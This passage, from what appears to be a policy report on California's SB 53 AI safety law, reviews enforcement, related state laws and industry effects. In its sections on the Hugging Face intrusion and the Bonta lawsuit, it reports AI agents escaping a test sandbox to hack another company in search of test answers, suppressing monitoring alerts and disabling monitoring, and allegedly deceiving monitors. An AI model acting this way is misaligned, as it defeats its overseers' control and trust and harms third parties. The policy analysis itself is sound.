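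That is only partly true of New York. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the original bill was not a copy of SB 53. California's influence came later, when lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought the act much closer to SB 53 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's, though Brookings still gives the $10 million figure.

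New York went further than California in three ways. Violations after the first can cost a company up to $3 million, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers, and companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours of discovering it, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois's SB 315 follows California's general approach but also requires independent audits every year from 2028. A similar requirement, planned for 2030, was one of the main things California's lawmakers dropped from SB 53. Californians may benefit from the Illinois audits, because a company's safety practices are unlikely to differ much between states. An auditor working under the Illinois law could well find problems that nobody in California is required to look for.

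The word "inspired" should be read with some caution because several contributors to the Carnegie report have a stake in SB 53's reputation. Two of them, Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had worked on the Working Group's report. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at Cal OES. Still, New York's amendments are good independent evidence that California's law influenced another state's, and Newsom's claim was largely right about the states.

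### The new laws on independent assessment

California itself returned to the subject of audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills:

- SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety risks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

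Bauer-Kahan said the state could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework," according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. That headline overstates the laws, because companies can still choose to assess themselves. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813's framework as voluntary, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), a report by CalMatters, notes that neither law makes companies use the assessors.

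Newsom said he signed the law because AI's scale and possible consequences called for action at every level of government. He added that the federal government "must step forward with robust, national regulations."

The two laws make more sense as preparation for compulsory audits. A state can hardly require every developer to hire a qualified auditor before anyone has decided who qualifies. Newsom soon moved in that direction, ordering state agencies on 18 September to recommend how to require outside evaluators and independent checks on companies' frameworks.

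### Has the Act pressed Washington to act?

The clearest federal response to state AI laws since the signing has been President Trump's executive order of December 2025. It called for national AI standards and told the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court (The Signal, *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*, 2026).

An executive order of this kind cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to preempt SB 53, or a court would have to strike it down, and by late November 2026 neither had happened. SB 53's duties began on 1 January 2026, and the Carnegie report published that November advised officials on how to carry them out.

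The closest court case concerned a different California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals," according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The company appealed, and a decision was expected later in 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

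A win for xAI could encourage companies to challenge SB 53, since it also compels them to publish information about their models. But one of xAI's arguments, that its training data is a trade secret, would be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

The federal route for incident reports appears to have gone unused. Cal OES can accept a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard is at least as strict, and there was no obvious candidate. In November 2026, Newsom complained of Washington's "reckless failure to create any form of meaningful AI oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

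Newsom, a likely candidate for president, had political reasons to put it so strongly. But Jefferson Public Radio also judged federal regulation unlikely, reporting that Trump remained committed to speeding up AI development and had called the industry's own appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy."

On 18 November Newsom took a new, 85-page plan for regulating AI to Washington and offered it as "a template" for federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). He had said much the same of SB 53 fourteen months earlier. But there is little evidence that the Act has moved the federal government towards the standards he wanted. It may even have pushed the government away from them, since the administration's draft order had named SB 53 as an example of what was wrong with state laws.

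The Act may still have some influence through its author, Scott Wiener. Voters elected him to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November 2026, and he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

### The first complaint under the Act

Whether the state can monitor AI developers, as Newsom claimed, depends partly on what they publish. Anthropic published a framework for complying with the Act in December 2025, and OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, was in force by early 2026. A watchdog soon cited OpenAI's framework against the company.

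In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said this rating triggered safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the model without those safeguards, which SB 53 forbids.

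*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. The company argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

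Critics attacked both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the Act's sponsors, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

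If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, OpenAI probably broke the law. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would not apply, because it covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework. An honest misreading might still reduce the penalty. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the company was not required to provide the public with more than it did.

Clarifying the text in a separate report is also questionable, because a framework would restrain a company very little if the company could settle every ambiguity in its own favour on the day it released a model. OpenAI would say that it only explained what the words already meant, so it had no change to justify.

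The complaint shows that disclosure did some of what supporters had hoped, since an outside group could compare a company's promise with its conduct and call the difference a violation of law. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the Act requires so little. It is unknown whether the complaint had any legal effect. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

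### What Cal OES can see

The incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to Cal OES are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders cannot find out how many the agency has received or whether officials acted on them.

The first official figures are due on 1 January 2027, when the agency begins its yearly incident reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the Attorney General must also begin yearly summaries of whistleblower reports. Both sets will be anonymised, so they may show how often people use the system, but probably not whether a particular company met its duties.

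A low number would also be hard to interpret. If Cal OES says it reviewed no critical safety incidents in 2026, that could mean that none happened, that companies failed to report them, or that the Act's definition excluded the incidents people were worried about.

Cal OES has acted more publicly on cybersecurity. In August 2026 the Governor of California (2026) announced a programme in which the agency would help state bodies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure detect and respond to cyberattacks. The programme may be useful if an AI model attacks a water utility, but it does not give the state information about what is happening inside AI companies, which was the point of SB 53's reporting rules.

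After almost a year, some basic questions about those rules were still open. Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still had to make good decisions about, among other things, how to sort information about incidents, how detailed frameworks should be, and which companies the law should cover. They also thought the state would have to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents.

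### Was the Hugging Face intrusion a critical safety incident?

The most important test of the reporting rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The state later alleged that about 700 agents took part and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

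OpenAI acknowledged in August that the models had bypassed its controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The damage seems to have been limited. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

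Whether OpenAI had to report this to Cal OES depends on the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury | The agents broke into two companies' systems | Any injury, and evidence that they reached such weights |
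| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by models that had evaded control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents | Any injury |
| Deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | The agents got past OpenAI's controls | Proof that they deceived OpenAI, and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely |

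On the facts reported so far, only the rule on deception could plausibly apply. Jefferson Public Radio left out that rule when it wrote that companies must report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

Several facts would decide the matter. The experimental models would have to count as frontier models, and only OpenAI knows whether they do.

The agents must also have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. An agent that escapes through an unguarded internet connection has evaded a control without deceiving anyone. If it also falsifies its activity log so that OpenAI's monitoring software detects only permitted work, it has deceived the company. The state alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior," but that is a general accusation about the models, and only detailed records from July could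 show whether it describes this attack.

The Act excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion probably would not help OpenAI, because the company was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would mislead their developer. The exclusion might help if the test's instructions had invited the agents to avoid detection by OpenAI itself.

The hardest question is whether the deception, if there was any, demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could point to the modest damage and the agents' narrow aim of passing a test. That argument would be awkward, though, because OpenAI publicly called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents could work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. If agents can do that to get test answers, they might attack a hospital or power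 company for an equally trivial reason.

If the incident qualified, OpenAI had to report it to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, so the report would have been due by 5 August at the latest, unless the company discovered the deception only afterwards. The detailed account it published on 26 August would have been too late, and publishing an account does not replace a report to Cal OES. OpenAI may have filed a report confidentially.

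A later discovery may fit the definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Suppressing an alert is closer to deception than breaking out of a test environment, but the state would still have to show an increase in catastrophic risk.

A law about losing control of AI has a serious weakness if it is so unclear whether a company had to report this case. The company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report hundreds of escaped agents hacking another business, as long as nobody was hurt.

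### Suing OpenAI under older laws

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could form part of such a case, but Bonta did not need the Act to sue.

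He alleged that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

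SB 53 would provide only a penalty, while the older laws offer other remedies as well. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The Unfair Competition Law's penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Either way, a court order would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

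According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. Bonta's office learned the larger number during an investigation in which it subpoenaed the company, and it accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

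California did respond to the incident, but it relied mainly on powers it had before Newsom signed SB 53. The response was also slow, since the lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI announced the attack.

Faster reporting alone would not have stopped the incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident cannot help before then. A law aimed at this problem would have to require companies to monitor their models closely during training and testing, as OpenAI asked California to require in August.

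### What Newsom asked for next

Newsom acknowledged the Act's limits most strongly in the plan he released two days after the lawsuit. The Government Operations Agency prepared the plan with advice from four outside experts, after consulting Cal OES. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and the governor's release describe recommendations that would change most of the main parts of SB 53.

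| | SB 53 | The November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company chooses its own | The state sets a minimum |
| Independent checks | None required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, mostly after someone is hurt | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident, including loss of control |
| Emergency shutdown | No power to order one | Companies must show they can shut models down, and the state can order it |
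| Whistleblowers | Certain employees | Contractors and former employees too |
| AI that helps to build new AI | No specific limits | Companies disclose how much computing they use for it, and the state can cap it |

The plan would also let the state license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so the labs keep working with them. A state-appointed auditor would have less reason to please the company it is checking.

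Much of this, including the outside audits, resembles Wiener's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener said in September that he was glad to see the framework he had "laid out in 2024" still guiding policy in 2026. The plan goes further than SB 1047 by letting officials order an emergency shutdown. The earlier bill required developers to be able to shut down their own models.

Newsom could fairly reply that the evidence had changed, since a mass escape of AI agents was a prediction in 2024 and had happened by late 2026. But SB 53 contributed less to that evidence than he might have hoped. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because the victim noticed it and the companies disclosed it, and the state learned the scale of the wider problem through an investigation.

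None of these recommendations is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the Legislature returns on 7 December 2026. In September he raised the possibility of a special session, but in late November AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, was still urging him to call one. The campaign also wanted an immediate cap on using AI to build AI, which the plan does not recommend. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority."

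### Has the industry continued to thrive?

California's AI industry has continued to thrive by ordinary measures. An August 2026 report found that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Budget projections suggested that the money had helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

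The total is impressive, but the comparisons published with it are inconsistent. The newspaper wrote that California received about 90 per cent of all venture capital in the United States, and also three times as much as every other state combined. Three times as much would be a share of 75 per cent. California is far ahead by either measure, but neither percentage is reliable enough to compare with an earlier year's.

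About half the money was linked to two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz had warned that the Act might entrench the biggest companies. This concentration of funding is consistent with his warning but is poor evidence for it, because investors already heavily favoured OpenAI before the Act took effect.

Newsom has treated the boom as proof of his claims. In a May 2026 executive order, he declared that laws he had signed on AI and other technology proved that innovation and economic growth were "fully compatible with common sense guardrails" (Governor of California, 2026). His office said in a release the same day that 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies were in California (Governor of California, 2026). But it had already used that number before he signed SB 53, so the number is not evidence of what happened afterwards.

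SB 53 did not stop investors from funding frontier AI in California, since $366 billion in investment arrived during the law's first year of operation. Few critics had predicted such a drastic effect, and smaller effects are much harder to detect.

One difficulty is that the cost of complying with the law may be too small to detect in investment figures. Brookings estimated that five to eight companies were subject to the law. If eight companies each spent $10 million a year on compliance, a made-up but not especially low figure, the total would be $80 million, or about 0.02 per cent of the venture capital that California attracted. Ten times that amount could still be indistinguishable from ordinary changes in investment.

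The Act's effect is also hard to isolate because there is no fair comparison. An economist would want to compare frontier developers that the Act covers with similar ones that it doesn't, but it covers such companies wherever they are headquartered, so a developer in Texas can't serve as the comparison. Comparing 2026 with 2025 wouldn't isolate the effect either, because the models improved greatly in between and demand for them grew.

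Company revenue would be no better a test. The leading developers sell to customers around the world, and a strong new model can raise sales by far more than a disclosure law could reduce them. Revenue also cannot show whether the rules deterred a small company from training a frontier model.

The part of the Act meant to help innovation directly has done little so far. CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, still needed a source of funding in November 2026. Newsom's experts suggested paying for it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, but California does not yet require those companies to hire auditors.
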